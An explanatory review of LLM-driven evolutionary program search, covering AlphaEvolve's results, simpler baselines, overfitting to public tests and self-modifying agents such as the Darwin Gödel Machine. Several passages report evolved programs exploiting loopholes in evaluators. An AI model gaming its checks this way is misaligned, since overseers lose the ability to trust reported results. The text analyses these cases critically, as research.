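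The last four products involve only the row or only the column, so each needs calculating just once. That takes two multiplications for each of the four rows and four columns, or 16. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two more, bringing the total to 48. But the identity relies on a₂b₂ being equal to b₂a₂, which generally isn't true when a₂ and b₂ are matrices. Winograd's method therefore fails when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, while AlphaEvolve's still works. Novikov and colleagues mention methods with this limitation in a footnote.

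Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by repeated splitting takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. This doesn't make the method faster in practice, because the count leaves out additions and the extra work of complex arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve also reduced the number of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 further mathematical problems as well, and report that it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Most of the improvements were small:

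| | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of circles packed into a square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |
| Bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

Other researchers soon improved on some of these results, as Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge.

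### Sixty-seven problems

The study by Georgiev and colleagues is a broader test, and it reports failures as well as successes. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao worked on it with Google DeepMind researchers, so the evaluation was not fully independent. The team applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Some of the known answers are already the best possible, so a match can be the best achievable result.

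One success involved Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The goal is to make them as small as possible in a grid with p positions along each axis, where p is prime. For three dimensions and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. If p is 13, that is at most 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the small part that follows them.

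Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved that the formula always holds, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that the four-dimensional set closely resembled one in an existing paper. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model might have encountered it, or work based on it, during training.

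Human guidance made a large difference. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first failed to find a known construction. When the researchers told it only that a set of that size was possible, it immediately made progress and eventually found several such sets. In another case, it produced a set so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analysing it. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and got a better result, which Tao developed in a separate paper. They also report that experts in a problem always got much better results with AlphaEvolve than non-experts.

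Estimates of the human effort differ. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two, often in fields where they weren't experts. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. These accounts are compatible if a first attempt is quick to set up but a good evaluator takes much longer. Georgiev and colleagues also had to deal with programs that exploited loopholes in their evaluators.

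They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of existing ideas, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new insight. Other AI systems have since gone further. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists several problems posed by Paul Erdős that OpenAI's GPT-5 models resolved, and ten results from an internal OpenAI model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's record looks like many small improvements, the most striking of which is the matrix method.

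### Engineering gains

In engineering, a small improvement can be valuable if the code runs often enough. One of Google's examples is the rule that ranks machines in its data centres when a new job arrives. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the machine with the highest score gets the job. Suppose that a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

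| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The job goes to the machine with 8 GB free, which then has room for exactly one more job of the same kind. On the other machine, a second job like it would use up the processor cores and leave 32 GB of memory unused.

Google evolved this rule in a simulator, tested it on more recent workloads and then introduced it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. This is one of Google's more convincing figures, because the company measured the effect in real use and compared it with the rule already in place.

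Google's other early results involve AI chips and the routines that run on them. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up matrix multiplications that made one routine 23% faster on average than the rule written by Google's experts did. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In a separate test, AlphaEvolve made a routine for attention, a central part of most language models, 32% faster, and human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every input. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips. Google's chip designers approved the change, but other design tools independently found the same saving later in the process, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

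A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) made many more claims. It reports that the system cut the extra data written by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%, and that its insights led to compiler changes that reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. It also reports that, with the system's help, a model for planning electricity flow through power grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and that Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

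All these figures come from Google or its customers. The later ones come with few details about the baselines, so it is hard to tell whether AlphaEvolve outperformed carefully tuned code or code that nobody had tried hard to improve. Google also has a commercial interest in the results. It offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an updated Google Cloud announcement (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

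### Cheaper searches and freer agents

Other teams have built versions of this kind of search and compare them mostly on benchmarks. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from the company Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs with fewer evaluations, which matters when each one is slow or expensive. It adapts its choice of language model during the run. The team applied it to packing circles, competition mathematics, programming contests and the training of language models.

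Outside tests of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency are mixed. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve reached its best score in fewer evaluations on seven of 11 tasks, but a search can also stop improving early because it gets stuck. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its best score after 62 evaluations and OpenEvolve after 100, but ShinkaEvolve's score was lower. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system beat both of them on six of nine problems with equal budgets. New platforms tend to do well in their own developers' comparisons, so these rankings are weak evidence of which one is best.

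Most of these platforms follow a fixed routine in which the language model only proposes edits. CORAL, built by Qu and colleagues, leaves more decisions to its agents. Each agent chooses which earlier programs to read, when to test a change and when to submit it to the evaluator. The agents work in separate copies of the code but share a folder of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. CORAL regularly reminds them to record what they have learned, and prompts them to reconsider their approach after several rounds without progress.

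The hardest tests included an Anthropic programming exercise where the goal is to make a program search a tree of data in as few processor cycles as possible. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles. In the table, every search for better code used Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Cycles | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best official result before | 1,363 | |
| OpenEvolve | 2,740 | 363 |
| CORAL, one agent | 1,350 | 56 |
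| CORAL, four agents | 1,103 | 596 |

The four agents cut the earlier record by 19%, but they used more than ten times as many evaluations as the single agent. Qu and colleagues tested whether sharing mattered by comparing four cooperating agents with the best of four separate runs. The cooperating agents did better on all three tasks tested. In the programming exercise, agents built on another agent's code in 36% of attempts, and those attempts produced about two-thirds of the new records. Notes and reusable tools helped even a single agent, whose result worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601 when it could not write them.

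Qu and colleagues also tested CORAL with one agent on six mathematical problems and five in systems software, the code that manages computers and networks. They claim new records on eight of the 11, but their rounded figures show six improvements, four ties and one slightly worse result. The improvements ranged from almost nothing in circle packing to 11% in a signal-processing problem. Among the software problems, the score for scheduling transactions improved by 5% and the score for transferring data between cloud providers improved by 2%. These benchmark gains don't show how the programs would perform in everyday use.

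Results depend on the language model as well as the platform. When Qu and colleagues used MiniMax M2.5 with a different coding tool, four agents broke none of the 11 records and tied only three.

### New algorithms for machine learning

Some searches evolve the methods used to build AI systems. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for better neural network designs, ways to prepare training data and training algorithms. It gives the language model a store of human research knowledge, and a separate component turns the results of each experiment into lessons for later rounds.

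*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,350 network designs in 1,773 rounds, 105 of which outperformed DeltaNet, a design by human researchers. The best one gained 0.97 points on a set of benchmarks. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* compares this with a gain of 0.34 points from a human design and calls the system nearly three times faster at improving itself. But that ratio measures the size of the gains, not their speed, and the system was designing other networks, not improving the language model that ran the search. The best of 1,350 designs will also tend to look better than it is if the same benchmarks are used to choose it and to report its score. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, described the system as a collaboration in which people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas.

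Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, tested an evolved algorithm more thoroughly. They used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that learn games with hidden information, such as poker. One family of these algorithms tracks regret, which measures how much better each action would have done than the strategy played. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them with probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds.

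The evaluator measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best response to everyone else's strategy. A score of zero means nobody can gain by switching. In small games a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, so chance doesn't affect the score. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. Each candidate played four small games for 1,000 rounds.

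Li and colleagues then compared the winner with seven human-designed algorithms on those four games and 14 others. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on all of them. To find out why, they removed its parts one at a time. The most important part left the first 500 rounds out of the average, which keeps early mistakes from affecting the final strategy. Without it, exploitability on the 14 other games typically rose a hundredfold. The 500-round delay is half the length of the evaluator's runs, so it might need changing for longer ones.

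Another part tracked how much the regrets fluctuated. Removing it made exploitability about seven times higher on the four original games but only about 7% higher on the new ones, so it mainly helped on the games used for selection. Li and colleagues then wrote a simpler version that kept only the three most useful ideas. Its exploitability was about six times the evolved algorithm's on the original games but typically about a quarter lower on the new ones.

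## How much of those discoveries is due to evolution?

Like the algorithm that Li and colleagues evolved, other programs may owe part of their score to a fit with the tests used for selection. A search can reach a high score in four ways:

- It finds new program structure, such as a different algorithm.
- It finds better constants, such as a step size or a number of repeats, for a structure that stays the same.
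- It draws out a solution that the language model could have written without any evolution.
- It fits the program to the particular tests in the evaluator, so the program does no better on other tests.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same program. Researchers test what the model can do alone by asking it for many independent programs, with the same total budget as the evolutionary search, and keeping the best. They measure the effect of constants by tuning only the numbers in one program. They can also resend the prompt that led to a breakthrough to check whether the breakthrough was a fluke, and run the finished program on tests that the search never used. No control tests directly for new structure, so researchers attribute to it whatever the other explanations don't account for.

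### What the model can do without evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares published systems with two much simpler methods. Repeated sampling sends the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in generations. From the second generation on, the prompt also contains three programs from the previous generation, with their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

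| Tasks | Budget for each method | Evolutionary system | Repeated sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten programming contest problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

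Sequential sampling did better than repeated sampling in the first two rows, so letting the model see earlier programs seems to help. The results cast more doubt on the value of elaborate rules for choosing those programs. Gideoni and colleagues count both methods as simple forms of code evolution. Commercial rivalry probably doesn't explain the results, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern. However, the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have affected some of the results.

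The budget also limits what the mathematical comparison can show. On the problem of touching spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, ShinkaEvolve reached 402, and the two simple methods each reached 438. However, sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's result on four of the nine problems, probably with much less money and less expert advice.

The way people set up a search can affect the result more than their choice of method. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search could try a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best-known circle packing in all three runs with the hints but in only one of three without them.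 The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, so a system can look more efficient because someone wrote the prompt to suit it.

Even a comparison with equal numbers of programs can be unfair, because an evolutionary prompt has to include the parent program and often several others. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in token use, where tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process. Using GPT-5 mini, they ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each system on each task, and generated 8,000 independent programs per task. An evolved program took about six times as many tokens to produce as an independent one.

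The researchers then gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed programs that exploited faults in the evaluators. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and was 1% behind in another. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. That problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

In Oved and colleagues' comparison, evolution's average lead over independent sampling was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens, which allowed independent sampling extra attempts. The change made little difference, although they conclude that evolution's advantage often results from how the budget is counted. On most of these tasks, independent sampling was close behind even without the extra attempts.

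A small percentage can still matter in mathematics. Evolution beat sampling by 1% to 4% in circle packing, while AlphaEvolve's record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%. The comparison stopped when the independent programs ran out. By then, evolution was still improving while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so a longer comparison would probably have favoured evolution more.

### Where the edits go

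*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how evolved programs come to score well. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains the programs, prompts and scores from 121 searches of 100 iterations each. The searches used four frameworks: OpenEvolve; ShinkaEvolve; GEPA, which has a language model draw written lessons from earlier attempts; and EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run. Five language models wrote the edits. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming contest problems. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun individual steps under changed conditions.

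A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and most edits belonged to more than one. Changing constants was the most common type but not the most likely to help. The odds of improving the score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a central part of the algorithm as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient. The odds were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library, but there were only 104 of these, and this was the one type where the language model's labels failed a check against a person's. The result for changes to the algorithm is firmer and rests on 1,075 edits. New structure did help, but most of the search effort went to other kinds of changes.

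The searches also repeatedly restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines that the same lineage had removed earlier. In one run, an edit replaced the setting `cooling_rate = 0.99992` with 0.99988, another edit restored the old value a few iterations later, and the cycle then repeated. The 30% also includes lines that match except for their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, according to the detailed description of the method, although Pelleriti and colleagues call the returning lines exact copies.

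This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is inevitable because deleted lines accumulate. Restoring a line can also be the right way to undo a bad edit, but when the same constant changes back and forth several times, the search is clearly wasting attempts.

The median winning program was only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contest problems, so most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's program for finding matrix methods accumulated changes over 15 mutations.

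### Can a breakthrough be repeated?

Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 points at which a search had found a new best program. For each one, they sent a model the original prompt ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original program, reaching 0.76 of its score in the median case.

The researchers take this as a sign that much of the gain comes from the prompt, including the earlier programs in it, and that the particular program is one of many the model might have written. That would suggest that evolution contributed to the discoveries, since selection assembles the prompt. However, reproducing 0.76 of the score doesn't mean reproducing 0.76 of the improvement. If a breakthrough raised the score from 0.90 to 1.00, a replay that scored 0.76 would be worse than the parent. In one of their examples, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score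 by going back to the parent program, so they reproduced none of the progress. The test shows that the exact programs are hard to repeat, but it doesn't show how much of each breakthrough was luck.

### The tuning gap

Pelleriti and colleagues measured the effect of constants more directly. They treat a program as a structure s with a list of adjustable numbers θ. If f is the score and f_evo is the best score of the whole evolutionary run, the tuning gap of a structure is

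Δ(s) = f_evo − max f(s(θ)), with the maximum taken over all values of θ.

If the gap is positive, evolution reached a score that no tuning of this structure can reach, so the rest of the gain must have come from changing the structure. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning this one program would have done at least as well as continuing evolution.

Nobody can try every value of θ, so a language model picked out up to eight constants in each program and suggested a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to decide what to try next, then tested 24 settings. The largest gain was on a Heilbronn problem, where the evolutionary run finished with a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations. Midway through the same run, evolution had found a program with a good structure but badly set constants, and this program scored 0.886 after tuning. The gap is 0.521 −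 0.886 = −0.365.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 mid-run programs in the sample. For 15 programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the run's final best score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. This comparison is small and covers only mathematical tasks. For six of the 36 programs, the best of the 24 new settings scored worse than the original, which suggests that tuning was sometimes too brief to find the maximum. Longer tuning could only make the measured gaps smaller.

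Evolution had already produced the structure of these programs before the tuning began, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning could replace the whole search. It does suggest that on mathematical tasks, tuning can achieve most of what the later iterations achieve, as well or better and with less compute.

### Language models against classical tuning

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested language models as tuners on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unfamiliar text, so lower is better. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, with five minutes per attempt, and ran each method three times. Some methods could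 change only 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, while others could rewrite the training code.

| Method | What it can change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B chooses settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Qwen3.5-27B edits the code | all the training code | 0.9814 |
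| Claude Opus 4.6 edits the code | all the training code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE tracks which regions have given good results and samples there more often. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the better ones. The study therefore tests what should propose the changes more than it tests evolution.

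The language model that could only choose settings did worse than random choice. It rarely ran out of memory, the most common failure for several other methods, but it stayed close to its starting point. Being able to edit code helped a great deal. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 falls short of the best classical method. However, its average differs from TPE's by 0.0002, while results varied by about ten times as much between runs of the same method, so the experiment doesn't establish which is better. On this task, rewriting the program gave no measurable advantage over tuning 14 settings.

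The best results came from Centaur, which Ferreira and colleagues built by combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every setting, and in 30% of attempts the language model receives CMA-ES's internal state and can replace the proposal. In one case the model rounded awkward batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware, and switched to a type of attention that uses less memory. Both changes relied on information that is not built into CMA-ES. Results were clearly worse when the model made 80% of the proposals. These results come from a single task, and the time limit did not count the language models' own computing time.

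### Better on the test, or better at the task?

The programming contests in EvoTrace have public tests, which guide the search, and private tests, which decide the real ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of framework and problem on the private tests. In nine, the final program scored higher than the starting program on both sets of tests. In another nine, it scored higher on the public tests but lower on the private ones. In the remaining 12, the private score didn't change.

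The researchers report that two of the four frameworks overfitted in this way on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX on three of eight, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. GEPA overfitted on one of seven. With so few problems for each framework, one more or one fewer case would change its rate substantially. Many of the losses were tiny, some only one or three rating points. Three were serious, and the frameworks did not fail on the same problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones.

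Chance can produce the same effect when an evaluator is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, repeated sampling and an older system called ADAS to design scaffolds that help a small model solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search tested dozens of scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times, and chose the highest scorer. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 questions. A human-designed scaffold that just takes the most common of several answers lost only about 5% and beat all the evolved ones.

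When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds ten times on the old questions, the scores were lower than before, so the searches had picked them partly because of lucky scores. The 2025 questions may also have been harder. After retesting, the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling were equally good. Repeated sampling found a better one when the researchers tested the most promising candidates more often before choosing.

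### Where diversity and selection do help

Supporters of evolutionary search can cite experiments in which removing part of the method made the results worse. In Core War, for example, Kumar and colleagues got worse results when they merged the whole MAP-Elites grid into one cell. *MadEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves algorithms for cosmology, also did better with an archive that protects different kinds of program than with a filter that only removes near-duplicates.

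The largest test of such parts had less favourable results. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with a greedy search and added the features of OpenEvolve one at a time. They compared 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. A larger archive of top programs brought no significant gain. Occasionally branching from any earlier program helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The full OpenEvolve design, with MAP-Elites and separate islands, generally ranked below simpler versions.

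This seems to contradict the parity example, where greedy search got stuck and MAP-Elites did not. One likely reason is that a language model can change several parts of a program at once, which lets it get past a drop in score that would stop a search making one small edit at a time. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) goes further and proposes a simple search over edits as a better alternative to both repeated sampling and full evolutionary systems. The greedy search still selects and edits programs, so the results from Gupta and colleagues are evidence against the extra machinery for diversity, not against evolution itself.

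The strongest evidence that building on earlier programs helps comes from the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues found large leads for evolution only on this problem, and Gupta and colleagues found that tree search, which spreads its effort over several branches, helped most clearly there. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, sequential sampling equalled AlphaEvolve's score of 0.0365, while repeated sampling reached only 0.0334. But tuning also produced its largest gain on this problem, so part of evolution's lead may come from better constants rather than new structure.

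Iteration can also help with practical tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing 64 programs per run. All three evolutionary versions kept improving as they generated more programs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The study gave each method the same number of programs but didn't equalize tokens, so prompting alone probably had a smaller token budget.

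The result of a comparison can also change with the size of the budget and how a team divides it. An earlier study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), varied both the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the system that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. On another, the best run length was well below what researchers commonly use, and the extra iterations would have been better used on new runs. Many published rankings are based on one run of one length. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which reports better and steadier results than its rivals at equal budgets, warns that results vary so much between runs that it is expensive to confirm an improvement.

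### Do better models need evolution less?

A stronger model writes better programs on the first attempt, which leaves less for evolution to add. It also makes better edits, which helps evolution. Stronger models could therefore increase or reduce evolution's contribution, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Some results suggest that elaborate search is becoming less important. Gideoni and colleagues cite a study by George Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple procedure was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. Some of the search may also be moving into the mutation step. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) generates mutations with coding agents instead of single model replies. These agents can run a program, test an idea and correct their own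 errors before they submit anything. According to Oved and colleagues, that study found on one task that a fixed number of tokens produced better results when used for deeper reasoning about each program than for more programs. Both approaches used evolution, so the comparison shows that fewer, better mutations can help, but not that selection is unnecessary.

Other results suggest that good models and good search strengthen each other. In autoresearch, Centaur's score improved from 0.9763 to 0.9739 (lower is better) when Opus 4.6 replaced the smaller Qwen model, and it still beat Opus 4.6 working alone. CORAL's cooperating agents already ran on a strong Claude model, and they also gained from building on one another's work.

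The most direct comparison again comes from Oved and colleagues, who repeated part of their study with two more models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again had a large lead on the Heilbronn problem and a small one in circle packing. When they tried a third model on the three software tasks, they found that the size of the lead depends on the model as well as the task. Because they tested the second and third models on different tasks, these results don't establish whether the lead shrinks steadily as models improve.

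## What happens when agents rewrite their own code?

A self-modifying agent edits the code that determines how it or its successors will work, so each improvement could make the next one easier to find. Systems like AlphaEvolve lack this feedback because the programs they evolve play no part in making the next change. Finding a better circle packing, for example, doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at searching. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines that design better machines, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea in 2003.

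Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. This requirement is a strong safeguard, because a harmful change could get through only if the proof's assumptions were wrong. It has also kept the machine theoretical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The change looks helpful, but its effect depends on the tasks and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to establish what a model with billions of weights will do on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

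### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes an agent's code and scores the new version on coding tasks, instead of requiring a proof that the change helps. Zhang and colleagues chose coding because editing one's own code is a coding task. They assume that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software also gets better at modifying itself.

The first agent is a deliberately simple Python program built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool that runs commands and another that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has five steps.

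1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. **Test the child.** It attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more. On the benchmark SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
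5. **Update the archive.** The system keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

The choice of parent depends on α, the share of tasks an agent solves, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. With three agents in the archive, the calculation might look like this.

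| Tasks solved | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 1/2 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 1/5 | 0.100 | 35% |

The agent that solves 40% is the most likely to be chosen as a parent because the best agent already has four children, which lower its chances. The weakest agent is still chosen about one time in six, so a low-scoring agent that might lead to better ones can have descendants.

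The language model's weights stay fixed, but an agent can change its prompts, tools and working routine. It can't edit the rules for choosing parents, testing children and filling the archive, so people keep control of selection. The system therefore evolves the scaffold around the model, which is a much narrower kind of self-improvement than Schmidhuber had in mind.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

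Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent solved 14.2% and the best evolved one 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so its gain on the full set was nearly a third smaller than it had appeared.

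These results are from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) rated the benchmark as flawed after an OpenAI audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions. These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing agents that use the same model on the same tasks.

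The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. These features are common in agents designed by people, so part of the improvement came from adding standard features that the first agent lacked. On SWE-bench, the best evolved agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent among those whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced.

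Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The second row is the most direct test of self-improvement. The archive grows as usual, but the original agent writes all the changes, so better agents never use their skills to improve their own code. Scores were 11 percentage points lower on SWE-bench and 10 lower on Polyglot.

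Removing the archive hurt performance far more, but that test also removes almost all selection, because the system passes on the latest agent as long as it still works, even if its score has fallen. The greedy version in the last row is a fairer test of open-ended exploration, and it lost 8 to 10 points. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a greedy search would have abandoned both.

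Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result was fairly stable. The repeats did not include the versions without self-improvement or without an archive. Those versions cost about $10,000 each, while a run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Some of the full system's lead could therefore come from extra testing.

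The researchers then tested the evolved scaffolds with different models and on different tasks.

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
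| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret all these results as evidence of general improvement. The first three rows support that interpretation. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, and it helped a newer Claude model more than the model it evolved with. But the scaffold from Polyglot, which evolved with o3-mini, barely helped the Claude models, so much of its gain may have come from fixing problems specific to o3-mini.

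### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents mainly by their own scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and others developed, instead uses the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this rate as S/(S + F), where S and F are the group's total successes and failures.

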